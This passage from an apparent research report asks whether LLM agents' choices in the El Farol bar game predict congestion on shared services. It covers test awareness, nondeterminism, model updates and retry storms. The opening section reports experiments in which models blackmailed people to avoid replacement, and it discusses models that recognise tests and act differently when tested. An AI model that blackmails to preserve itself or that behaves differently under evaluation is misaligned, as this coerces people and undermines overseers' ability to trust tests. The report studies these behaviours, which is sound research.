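The gap is large, but the runs were grouped by whether the model itself described the scenario as real. Believing the scenario was real may have led the model to blackmail, or the model may have been more likely to describe the scenario as real when it was already heading toward blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behavior.

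The notice about evaluations itself seems to have had a large effect. Even if the model had resorted to blackmail in every run where it took no position on whether the scenario was real, the overall rate would have been only about 30%. In Anthropic's main experiments without the notice, the rate was 96% when the model had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans and 86% when it faced only replacement. Anthropic suggests that models may normally assume a scenario is real unless somebody raises the question. But the rate was well below 86% even when the model decided the scenario was real, so the notice may have made it more careful regardless of what it concluded.

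The model's motive is also disputed. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi cites a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the model's self-preservation depended on one line of the system prompt. If so, the model was partly following its prompt, as the players in the bar game do when they try to win.

These percentages don't carry over to a resource game, and the direction of the effect may not either. A model that suspects a blackmail test can tell what a good result would look like, because blackmail is plainly wrong, but in El Farol neither GO nor STAY is wrong. A model might stay home more often if it thinks the test is about cooperation, or go more often if it thinks the test is about winning.

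Much would then depend on what the model thinks the experimenter wants. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that a tendency to please researchers, rather than a hidden plan, drives some of the bad behavior that models show in tests. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

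### Awareness that a model doesn't mention

The simplest check for test awareness is to search a model's output for remarks about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned evaluation so often.

A lack of such remarks is harder to interpret. Heidari and colleagues searched the internal activity of six open-weight models for a signal that separates tests from ordinary use. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair telling the model it was talking to a real user and the other telling it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They calculated a score from the differences in activity and then applied it to new material. When a genuine user message was compared with a test question, the score at each model's best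 layer rated the user message as more like real use over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the test questions gave no hint that it had recognized a test, and the internal score hardly predicted which answers would contain one. Genuine messages and test questions differ in style as well as purpose, so the score may partly measure style. Even so, a researcher can't conclude that a model treated a game as real work just because its answers gave no hint of recognizing a test.

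How often models mention a test also depends on the task. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examines whether models admit to following hints about a preferred answer. For 11 of its 15 models, fewer than 5% of runs in every condition showed signs of test awareness. The average was 2.7% when the hint came in a user's message and 0.9% when it came from a tool. Excluding the runs with these signs barely changed the study's main comparison.

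Anyone running a resource game could likewise recalculate the overload rate without the runs in which a model mentions a test. An unchanged rate would be mildly reassuring. In a later audit on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic drew its main case studies from runs in which the model didn't say it was in an evaluation, but acknowledged that this was far from enough to rule out subtler awareness.

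### Agents with real money and goods

Some trials use real stakes. In Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office. The model lost money, partly because it sold things below cost and gave discounts to customers who asked for them. The real losses evidently didn't make the model careful, though Anthropic bore them rather than the model. Anthropic also didn't run a simulated shop for comparison, so it's unclear whether real money affected the model's behavior.

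A marketplace trial came closer to a comparison. According to NDTV, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 in December 2025 to buy one another's belongings through Claude agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* explains that the agents struck deals without asking their owners, in four separate versions of the market. Employees then exchanged goods according to the deals from only one version. VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that two versions used only Claude Opus 4.5 and that the real market used Opus agents.

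If the real market was one of the two that used only Opus, the other was an almost perfect control, with the same people and the same model but no goods changing hands. But comparing the two could reveal an effect of stakes on the agents only if the agents knew which market was real. If their prompts were identical, any difference between the two markets was due to chance.

The largest record comes from cryptocurrency trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 accounts that users funded with real cryptocurrency (ether). In each account, an agent running Qwen3-235B traded 12 memecoins, currencies that mostly began as jokes, for 21 days. A second group of agents in the paper traded at live prices, mostly with imaginary accounts of $10,000 but also with a small amount of real capital. Neither group showed any skill at predicting which way prices would move,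 and the second group lost money.

The paper attributes the agents' behavior mainly to the operating layer, the software and settings that surround the model. The second group includes both imaginary and real accounts, which would allow a direct test of whether real money affects the agents' behavior. For a fair test, the researchers would have to assign similar agents to the two kinds of account at random.

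*Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) appears to describe the same event as the first group. The users knew they could lose their money and configured the agents themselves, so they were the ones with something at stake. The paper's data on herding, where agents follow one another into the same trades, are observational. Although the deployment used real money, the strongest evidence about causes comes from comparing prompts before the launch, partly on replayed market scenarios, which is encouraging for anyone who works with simulations.

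### Would real stakes change the result?

An experimenter could reply that language models need real stakes less than people do. An unpaid participant may get bored or want to look generous, while a model follows the same instruction whether or not anybody pays. GPT-4o's indifference to the value of a point fits this view. The growing caution of newer models at $10 million does not fit it, but those models were reacting only to text, and an experimenter can add text describing the stakes to a game.

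The reply is probably right about an agent that nobody modifies and that receives the same inputs in the game as in deployment. It fails if the model treats the game as a test, and it doesn't address the agents' owners.

An experiment could separate these effects. Several agents would do useful work through an interface with a limited quota. The experimenters would randomly vary whether the prompt called the job real work, called it a test, or did neither. Separately, they would vary whether the interface was real or a simulation that returned the same kinds of delays and errors.

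If the description changed the overload rate, awareness of being tested would matter, and the size of the change would suggest how inaccurate a game that looks like a test might be. If only the switch from a simulated to a real interface changed the rate, the simulation would probably be the cause, since its delays and errors must have differed from the real ones. If neither had an effect, the lack of real stakes would be a minor problem for agents that nobody changes.

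Detecting a change from 50% to 60% with the usual statistical power would take nearly 400 independent runs per condition. That many runs are practical in a simulation but not on a service that people depend on. Telling an agent that its real work is only a test could also make it careless. Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, which increases exposure to harm gradually. The first real quota might therefore be one where running out would delay a report by a few minutes.

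The last stage would add the agents' owners, who would lose money for late work. Every evening, they could change their agents' prompts, models and retry settings, or buy priority. Owners in comparison groups would face the same losses but couldn't change anything. If overload rose or fell over several weeks only in the groups that could make changes, the difference would come from the owners' reactions. Each group would count as one observation, however many requests its agents sent, so this stage would need dozens of groups.

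## Model updates and run-to-run variation

An agent can behave differently tomorrow even if its owner changes nothing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At any temperature setting above zero, it draws each token at random from a set of probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token, but some variation remains because the computation doesn't give exactly the same result every time. The provider may also replace the model without changing its name.

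Running a simulation more times averages out the random draws and the computational noise, but it doesn't correct for a model being replaced, because all the runs used the old model.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when identical prompts were repeated at temperature zero, about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's runs produced distinct outputs, compared with 9% for llama3.1-8b. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text. A new text can still contain the same decision, since a player can justify GO in many ways.

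### Why temperature zero isn't enough

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines traced the remaining variation to changes in the order in which computers add numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

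A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. To run fast, the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the probabilities for one user's next token depend very slightly on how many other people are using the service.

Run-to-run variation rarely matters when the model strongly favors one token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in their probabilities can decide which one the model picks.

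Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. The first 102 tokens were identical in all of them. At the next token, 992 texts continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". When the company rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the fix increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

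Agents add another source of variation because they usually resend their whole transcript at every step, and servers save time by reusing stored calculations for the part they have already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse on 80 tool-using episodes of about ten requests each, at temperature zero with one request at a time. With reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token. Turning reuse on changed 37.4% of episodes for one Qwen2.5 model, and 82.5% when the server stored the model's weights in four bits instead of 16, a common way to save memory.

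In an El Farol game, one changed token can affect every player. Suppose a near-tie between the two answers changes one player's choice from STAY to GO in round 12. Attendance rises by one, and every player's next prompt includes the new figure. From then on, every player's prompts differ from those in the original run, and the two runs may never match again.

Four players make 400 decisions in 100 rounds. If computational noise changed one decision in 1,000, about a third of runs would contain at least one change. If it changed eight in 1,000, the share that diverged in the Feynman test, 96% of runs would. Nobody has measured how often noise actually changes a choice between GO and STAY.

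This noise probably has little effect on the average overload rate. In some of Mori and Johnson's runs, the experimenters' code reversed 15% of the answers, or about 60 of 400 decisions. *Same Request, Different Answer* also found that reuse changed some answers to math problems from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. The noise matters more in games that can settle into different lasting patterns, such as the naming game.

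Variation between runs is easier to see in agents doing longer tasks. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, using three models and two scaffolds. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

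Setting the temperature to zero didn't make these scores steadier, and it sometimes changed the average. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. An experimenter who uses temperature zero for repeatability may therefore be studying an agent that behaves differently from the deployed one, and still not get exactly repeatable results.

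### Counting runs instead of rounds

Rounds within a run aren't independent, because players react to past attendance. Suppose five runs of 100 rounds each have overload in 30%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 70% of rounds, an average of 50%. Treating these as 500 independent rounds would give a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 54%.

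But the experimenter has only five independent observations, one for each run. Their standard deviation is 14.6 points, so the interval is

50 ± 2.78 × 14.6/√5,

or about 32% to 68%. The factor 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of the spread.

It takes little dependence between rounds to widen the interval this much. If a run has m rounds, the overload rate is p, and any two rounds in the run have an average correlation of r, the variance of the run's overload rate is

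[p(1 − p)/m] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

In the example, r is just under 0.08, so the 500 rounds carry about as much information as 59 independent ones. If r stayed the same, doubling the length of each run would reduce the standard deviation only from 14.6 to 14.2 points. Playing 20 runs instead of five would narrow the interval to about seven points either way.

The correlation between rounds can also be negative. A group that overloads the bar every other round has an overload rate of 50% in every run, so its rate varies less between runs than it would if the rounds were independent. The experimenter has to look at the variation between runs to find out which case applies.

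Mori and Johnson don't report how much overload rates varied between runs. Their four-player experiments with large models had 20 players, or five runs. If the small models also had five runs, and overload rates varied as in the example, the 95% interval for the difference between large and small models would be about ±21 points. The measured gap is 18.7 points, so it could be due to chance. If each group instead had 500 independent rounds, the interval would be only about ±6 points, and the gap would look decisive.

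They warn that players in the same run influence one another, so their effective sample is much smaller than 154 players. Publishing a rate for each run would let readers calculate the interval themselves. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) similarly plots the results of whole runs of the prisoner's dilemma.

### When the model behind the name changes

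Even a narrow interval describes only the model version that played the game. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) gave early evidence that a service can change substantially within months. The paper tested whether GPT-4 could tell if a number was prime, using 1,000 numbers, half of them prime. The March 2023 version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%, while GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6% to 76.2%.

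The June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, so it almost always gave the same answer, whatever the number. If agents in an El Farol game shifted toward GO in the same way, the bar would be overcrowded in almost every round.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 strategic games. The table shows how often successive versions of two product lines cooperated.

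| Product line | Oldest version | Next version | Newest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Mini models | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| Google's Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8% |

A forecaster who tested the oldest versions would have expected OpenAI's to be the more cooperative model, but that forecast would have been badly wrong two versions later. Anthropic's four larger models varied less, all cooperating between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time.

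Affonso describes a 33-fold decline in cooperation at OpenAI, but that figure compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which is in a smaller size class. Among the Mini models the decline is eightfold, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A new version can therefore behave very differently from an earlier one, but the results don't show that all of a company's models are changing in the same direction.

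Scores in coordination games differed less, ranging from 0.62 to 0.85 across the 25 models. This is somewhat reassuring, but a summary coordination score doesn't measure how often a model would choose GO. In a large population, a modest change in that rate can greatly change how often overload occurs.

A model's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. In *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies*, Wu and Xiao (2026) asked models whether to give part of their money to a partner. When the models knew nothing about the partner, the rate of giving rose from roughly 60% to 93% within days under the same model name. Most of the paper's conditions have only 24 decisions. If these samples were that small, chance would rarely produce such a large change, but its true size would be uncertain by about 20 points either way.

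The direction of some effects was more stable. Telling a model that its partner had previously kept a donation reduced giving across versions, while the same report about somebody else had no detectable effect. But even the direction of an effect may not last. One version responded strongly when the prompt gave the reports about a partner as a percentage, and another version of the same model did not.

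### How long a result lasts

The four version-to-version changes in cooperation rate in the table average 23 percentage points. A rate measured on the previous version could therefore be wrong for the current one by about that much, however precise the measurement was. This rough estimate rests on two product lines and may be too high for others. Wu and Xiao's result suggests that a rate can also go out of date within days.

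By this standard, the El Farol rates were already old when Mori and Johnson published them. The versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo they used date from early 2024, about two years earlier, and they say the results may not hold for newer versions.

A pattern that holds across many models should last longer than a rate measured in one of them. In public goods games, where players can keep their money or put it into a common pool, people typically contribute less as the rounds go by. Bin Tareaf found such a decline in only one of the eleven small models with complete results, and seven ended up contributing more than at the start. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found flat or rising contributions at all six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A forecaster can be more confident that the next small model's contributions will stay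 flat or rise than that it will contribute at any particular rate.

By Laplace's rule of succession, a pattern that has held in all n versions tested has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of holding in the next one. That is 75% after two versions and 92% after ten. The rule assumes that the next version is like another random draw from the same pool. The real chance is probably lower, because versions from one developer resemble each other and a new training method can produce a model unlike any of them.

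Mori and Johnson's claim that larger models cause more overload is a pattern of this kind, so it could still hold after model updates even if their 72.5% figure doesn't. But they compare only one large and one small model from each of three developers, and the road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues doesn't support a simple rule in either direction.

Results that follow from the rules of the game don't change when models are updated. With four players and two places, the symmetric equilibrium under Mori and Johnson's payoffs will still produce overload in 57% of rounds after all the models in their paper have been replaced.

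### Making results repeatable

The simplest precaution is to use and report a dated version name. Mori and Johnson give dated names for two of their six models and recommend exact version names for future work. In their later runs, Wu and Xiao also record the model identity that the provider returns with each answer. Even with a dated version, though, the provider can change the servers or their software, and it can eventually withdraw the version.

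Researchers can keep open-weight models for as long as they like. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 on his own hardware in 360 combinations of size, temperature and other settings, so another researcher could repeat the whole design years later. Using four-bit rather than eight-bit weights had no systematic effect on average behavior, which fits the finding that numerical changes can alter many individual episodes without changing the average. The drawback is that very few deployed agents may run on an old open model.

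An experimenter can test a commercial model regularly without rerunning the full game. Every week, the experimenter could give the model the same set of attendance histories and ask for GO or STAY after each one. No answer affects a later prompt, so each call can count as a separate observation. About 400 calls a week would usually be enough to detect a shift in the GO rate from 50% to 60% between one week and the next. If the rate moved, the experimenter would rerun the full game.

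When a provider announces a replacement model, experimenters should run the old and new versions side by side while both are available. If they compare the new version's results with last year's results from the old one, they can't separate the effect of the new model from the effects of any changes to the prompts, servers or code.

### Populations with several versions

All of these checks concern one version at a time, but owners upgrade their agents at different times, so a deployed population usually contains several versions. Suppose 1,000 agents choose independently whether to compete for 500 places, and the old version competes 45% of the time and the new one 55%. Overload occurs in about 10% of rounds when 30% of owners have upgraded, and in about 89% when 70% have. A few weeks of ordinary upgrades could therefore make the service unusable.

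If the owners instead use an undated model name, the provider can switch all their agents to a new model on the same day. Dated names spread the change out, which gives the service's operator time to notice rising demand.

Testing each version alone can't show how a mixture will behave. Suppose four players share a resource with room for two, and the old version always goes while the new one always stays. Four old players overload the resource in every round, and four new players leave it empty. Two of each fill it exactly, although averaging the two single-version results would predict overload half the time. Affonso had models from different developers play against each other, with five trials per pairing. An El Farol experiment could test mixtures of versions by starting with four players on the old version and switching them to the new one, one at a time.

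## Retries, rate limits and other surrounding software as causes of congestion

In every game so far, a model decides each round whether to compete for a place. In deployment, fixed rules in the agent's scaffold and in the service determine many of the decisions that affect load. If those rules cause most of the congestion, a game about strategic choice covers only a minor part of the problem.

### One request, step by step

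After a coding agent edits a file, its scaffold sends the transcript to the provider's interface to get the model's next action, and starts a timer. A rate limiter counts what the account has sent in the past minute. If the count is too high, the interface returns an error, sometimes with a suggested waiting time, and the scaffold waits before sending the same request again. Once accepted, the request may sit in a queue until a scheduler assigns it to a machine, which then runs the model.

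The usual rule for waiting is exponential backoff with jitter, which roughly doubles the delay after each failure and adds a random amount. In the version that Agyemang and colleagues use, the delay before retry k is

d_k = min(d_max, d_base · 2^k + U),

where U is a random number between 0 and d_base. With a base of one second and k counted from zero, the agent waits one to two seconds, then two to three, then four to five, up to the maximum.

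| Step | What determines it | The model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a task | The owner or a schedule | Usually none |
| Sending a request | The scaffold | Its last answer may have called for the request |
| Giving up on a slow answer | A timeout setting | None |
| Refusing the request | The rate limiter | None |
| Waiting and retrying | The scaffold or a software library | None for calls to the model, sometimes a choice for calls to tools |
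| Queueing and scheduling | The provider | None |
| Choosing the next action | The model | All of it |

When the model's own API is congested and refuses a request, the model doesn't run, so any retry has to come from the surrounding code. If the refusal comes from a tool such as a search engine or a code repository, the scaffold may instead pass the error to the model, which can try again, do something else or give up.

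### How retries multiply demand

Programmers use retries because they work well against isolated failures, but retries work badly when the failures come from overload. If 1% of requests fail at random, allowing three retries cuts the share that fail for good to one in a hundred million and adds only 1% to the load.

Suppose a service can complete 100 requests a second and receives 110 new ones, and clients retry each failed request up to three times. Let f be the chance that an attempt fails once the load has settled. The total load is

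L = 110(1 + f + f² + f³),

and the service completes L(1 − f) = 100. Combining the two gives 110(1 − f⁴) = 100, so f is about 0.55 and L is about 222.

With retries, new demand only 10% above capacity has more than doubled the load. The retries don't get more work done, since ten requests a second still fail for good, as they would without retries. Each further retry that clients allow adds about 40 requests a second. The overload in this example doesn't require any client to think about what the others will do.

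The calculation assumes that refusing a request takes no work, which isn't always realistic. Google's *Handling Overload* points out that refusing a request can take almost as much work as answering it when the answer is a simple memory lookup. If a refusal takes a fifth of the work of a completed request, the same clients send about 400 requests a second, and the service completes only 25 of them. Refusing a request probably takes little computation compared with running a large language model, so this is a bigger danger for the databases and other tools that agents call.

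The table compares several ways of handling the same 110 new requests.

| Rule | Total requests a second, if refusals are free | Completed, if refusals are free | Completed, if a refusal costs a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 110 | 100 | 98 |
| Up to three retries | 222 | 100 | 25 |
| Up to three retries with backoff | 222 | 100 | 25 |
| Retries capped at 10% of successes | 120 | 100 | 95 |
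| Excess work held back before it reaches the service | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The 10% cap is a retry budget, which *Good Retry Bad Retry* recommends because it limits the extra traffic no matter how long the problem lasts. Holding work back is a form of admission control, and it suits agents well because an agent that starts and then fails halfway may lose everything it has done.

Backoff doesn't change the load in this example because it only moves retries to a later second, when new requests and other delayed retries are arriving. It does help with a short burst. If 300 requests arrive in one second and few follow, spreading the leftover 200 over the next several seconds lets the service complete them all.

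But the example assumes that new requests keep arriving however slow the service gets. *What is Backoff For?* (Brooker, 2022) argues that backoff is effective against lasting overload when a small number of clients each send one request at a time, because a client that is waiting to retry isn't sending anything new. A coding agent usually sends one request at a time, since it needs the answer to one model call before it can make the next.

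Suppose 1,000 agents share a service that completes 100 requests a second, and each agent spends five seconds on other work between an answer and its next request. At any moment, about 500 agents are doing other work and 500 are waiting. The service receives about 600 requests a second if the waiting agents retry every second, and about 150 if they retry every ten seconds. The longer delay cuts the load by three quarters, and the average wait is still five seconds.

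*Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* reports measurements that fit this account. When many clients submitted batch jobs to a queue, throughput fell to zero above about 400 clients if they retried after a fixed delay, but stayed high if they used a method based on exponential backoff.

A deployed population lies somewhere between the two examples. Each agent waits for its own answers, but owners may keep starting new agents whether or not the old ones have finished. Forecasting the load therefore requires an estimate of how much the arrival of new work slows when the service slows. Mori and Johnson's game can't provide that estimate, because it has the same players in every round and no work carries over from one round to the next.

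Retries at different layers can also multiply one another. If a software library makes up to four attempts, the scaffold calls the library up to four times, and the model asks for the tool up to four times, a single action can produce 64 requests. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites another study, RetryGuard, which found that default retry handling can raise resource use to more than ten times its normal level.

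### Congestion that outlasts its cause

In October 1986, the data rate between the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, a few hundred yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40. Much of the traffic consisted of packets that computers were resending even though the originals hadn't been lost. Van Jacobson published the remedy in 1988. He proposed that computers estimate delays more accurately before resending and wait longer after each failure. They should also start slowly, speed up gradually while packets get through, and slow down sharply when packets go missing.

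These rules went into the networking code of Berkeley Unix, so users of that system got them with an update, without having to choose them. A new retry rule in a popular agent framework could spread the same way, whether it was better or worse than the old one.

Engineers now call the most persistent cases of congestion metastable failures, a term from *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021). A trigger such as a burst of traffic overloads a system, and a feedback loop, which retries can create, keeps it overloaded after the trigger has gone.

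By the earlier arithmetic, such a failure can happen even when new demand is below capacity. Suppose 90 new requests arrive every second, the service could complete 100, and a refusal again takes a fifth of the capacity that a completed request does. Normally every request succeeds at the first attempt. But the service has a second stable state, in which clients send about 231 requests a second, refusals take up a third of the capacity, and the service completes only 67 requests a second. A burst that keeps the total load above roughly 152 requests a second for long enough will push the service into this state. To get it out, the operator has to keep new demand below about 88 requests a second until the retries subside.

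*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example. A server completes three requests a round, and when more than four are waiting, clients send up to three repeats a round. The queue empties after a burst of eight requests. But after a burst of ten, three repeats replace the three completed requests every round, so the queue never empties, even if clients send no new requests.

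Backoff can prevent the same feedback loop from causing lasting congestion when capacity is sufficient, although it can't make a service complete 110 requests a second when it has room for 100. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulate a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and receives 30 new ones. Clients resend any unanswered request every four steps. A long enough burst of requests starts a permanent overload, partly because the server keeps answering repeats of requests it has already served. Exponential backoff eliminates the overload but adds delay, while serving original requests before repeats eliminates it without that delay.

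Real outages follow this pattern too. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 metastable failures, plus one at Twitter that they studied from inside. Retries sustained 11 of the 21. At least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in the preceding decade were metastable. When the reports gave a duration, it was most often four to ten hours. Engineers usually had to reduce the load to end the failure.

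Huang and colleagues chose these 21 cases by looking for signs of a feedback loop in incidents serious enough to be reported publicly. The share sustained by retries therefore applies to known metastable failures and is weak evidence about outages in general. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), which has co-authors at a large cloud provider, says that existing safeguards prevent or limit the vast majority of failures. Farahbakhsh and colleagues (2025) add that, in the very large system they know from experience, load spikes, capacity drops and retry storms account for at most a small part of metastable behavior.

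Still, all of this happened in ordinary software, so severe congestion doesn't require anything like a strategic choice between GO and STAY. We can't tell from the record how much such choices would add to congestion once agents start making them.

### Timers set to the full hour

People schedule many programs to run at regular intervals, often at round times. Suppose 3,600 owners each run an agent once an hour, and each run sends ten requests within a minute. If the runs are spread evenly over the hour, the service receives ten requests a second. If every run starts on the hour, the service receives 600 a second for a minute, and a service that completes 100 a second takes six minutes to process them, even without retries. Starting each run after a random delay of up to ten minutes would reduce the peak to about 60 requests a second.

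A shared timer brings the correlation between agents in the formula for the variance of total demand close to 1, even if their models have nothing in common, so an operator who sees agents surge together can't infer that they reason alike. A simple way to check for a timer effect is to move some owners' schedules by a few minutes and see whether their part of the surge moves too.

A rate limiter can also synchronize agents. If a quota resets at the start of each minute and the error message gives every client that time for its retry, they all retry together. When the service suggests a waiting time, the retry rule that Agyemang and colleagues use applies it in place of the computed delay, which removes the delay's random part. Their system can contain the resulting surge because it also limits how many requests run at once. Agents with separate owners and the same retry rule share no such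 limit.

### The eleven coding agents

Three of eleven coding agents failed on a shared account, wasting about 135,000 tokens. The incident looks like direct evidence that the scaffold matters. Agyemang and colleagues argue that all eleven would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

However, they report no rerun with staggered starts, and the cause of the failures isn't certain. Two agents lost their connections, and the third received error 502, which indicates a fault between servers, rather than 429, the standard error for exceeding a rate limit. All eleven agents also sent their traffic through a single proxy, a program that forwards requests, so the proxy may have caused the failures.

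Agyemang and colleagues then built HiveMind, a proxy that limits simultaneous requests, tracks the quota and retries failed requests for the agents. The limit on simultaneous requests, adapted from Jacobson's remedy, rises while answers come quickly and halves after an error. In simulations with 10 to 50 agents, 72% to 100% of agents failed without HiveMind and 0% to 18% failed with it.

The simulated agents contain no language model. Each one makes a series of calls to a mock interface and stops permanently at the first error that reaches it. With a limit of 50 requests a minute, all the agents kept running when there were five, and all of them stopped when there were ten. The change is so abrupt because a single refusal stops a simulated agent, whereas an agent with ordinary retry code would wait and continue.

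Random errors, rather than crowding, may have caused some of the failures. In the scenario based on the real incident, each call had a 13% chance of a random server error or lost connection, whatever the load. An agent making nine calls would therefore have a 71% chance of at least one such error, even if no other agents were using the service. That is close to the 73% of simulated agents (eight of eleven) that failed without HiveMind.

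To find out which parts of HiveMind mattered, Agyemang and colleagues switched them off in turn in this scenario.

| Configuration | Agents that died, of 11 |
|---|---|
| Everything on | 0 |
| No limit on simultaneous requests | 0 |
| No quota tracking | 0 |
| No adjustment to delays and errors | 1 |
| No retries | 7 |
| Only the limit on simultaneous requests | 9 |

They conclude that retrying is the most important part of the system. This follows almost directly from the setup, because the agents die at the first error they see and retrying hides errors from them. Small differences in the table mean little, since two of the eleven agents died in the same scenario in the main comparison, with the full system on.

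Agyemang and colleagues argue that agents with their own retry code would all retry at the same moment and hit the limit again. That can happen, but jitter exists to prevent it. They didn't test agents that retry individually with jitter, which is the comparison that would matter most.

HiveMind's only controlled runs with real models used ten agents and a small Qwen model on two local servers. In the reported comparison, no agent failed with or without HiveMind, because these servers queue requests instead of refusing them. The test was light, with only three calls per agent, but it illustrates that the same number of agents can cause failures on a service that refuses requests and none on one that queues them.

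### Moves made by the game's software

Game experiments also run on scaffolds, and the software sometimes has to make a move for an agent. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents negotiate over a shared pool of resources and then each submit an order. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither agent earns anything that round, so the game is similar to El Farol.

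The software retries a model call up to ten times after rate-limit errors, with delays that grow from two seconds to two minutes. One move can therefore take about ten minutes, during which the game is paused. On a real service, the other agents would keep working.

Across 950 games, sustained rate limits used up all the retries 20 times, and each time the software filled in an order of zero. All 20 cases came from Qwen 3.6 Plus, a model used only in exploratory runs, and Yao and colleagues excluded the affected rounds from their analyses. An order of zero can't exceed the supply, so including those rounds would have made missing responses look like restraint.

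Invalid or badly formatted answers were much more common, making up 436 of the 496 logged errors. After such an answer, the software prompted the model again up to three times. A deployed scaffold might retry too, or it might drop the task, and the choice changes how capable the agent appears.

When answers are missing from an El Farol experiment, the experimenter can calculate the overload rate twice, once with them recorded as STAY, which lowers attendance, and once with them recorded as GO, which raises it. If eight of the 400 answers in a 100-round game are missing, the two rates can differ by at most eight percentage points, not counting any effect of the recorded attendance on later rounds. Reporting the number of missing answers for each model would also show whether a difference between models comes from their providers' rate limits.

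### Choices that models still make

The case for blaming congestion on the scaffold is weaker when owners leave more decisions to the model. An agent may decide how many helper agents to start, how often to check whether a test has finished, and whether to repeat a failed tool call. These choices affect the amount of demand that the retry rules multiply.

Suppose 22 tasks arrive every second, and the model starts four helpers for each, which send one request apiece. The service receives 88 requests a second and completes them all. If the model starts five helpers instead, new demand rises to 110 requests a second, and with three retries the total load reaches 222. A 25% increase in helpers therefore raises the load by about 150%. The model's choice pushed demand over capacity, and retries added most of the extra load, so both contributed to the congestion.

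How often agents check for results can affect congestion just as much. A thousand agents that each check every five seconds send 200 requests a second, compared with about 17 if they check once a minute.

Models also write retry rules for other programs. An agent that has to download several thousand files may write a script that sets the number of parallel connections and the delay after an error. The script then applies these settings repeatedly without further decisions from the model, like the Python programs that Willis and colleagues had models write to implement strategies.

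Few of these choices are necessarily strategic. A model that starts five helpers because a task has five parts isn't responding to other agents. The choice becomes strategic if the model starts fewer helpers because it predicts that the service will be crowded, or runs a job at 3:17 because it predicts that all the other agents will run theirs at 3:00. El Farol may be informative about strategic choices like these, but only if agents make them.

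Measuring these habits well would help more than running more bar games. HiveMind's simulations can't provide the measurements because they contain no models, and in the negotiation game the software handled rate-limit errors without calling the model. An experimenter could give agents ordinary coding tasks and have one of their tools return a rate-limit error with a suggested wait of 30 seconds. The log would record whether the agent retried at once, waited, worked on something else or gave up, along with how many helpers it started and how often it checked for results. Repeating the tasks with different models and scaffolds would separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

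The operator of a real service could collect similar data by splitting the load into three factors:

requests per second = tasks per second × distinct requests per task × attempts per request.

The scaffold mainly controls the number of attempts per request, while the model can affect the number of distinct requests per task. If distinct requests vary widely between models and attempts per request stay close to one, the model affects load more than the scaffold does. An experimenter could then test whether agents start fewer helpers when they learn that the service is busy, which would be a more realistic choice to study than whether to visit a bar.

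## Experiments in which agents share real resources

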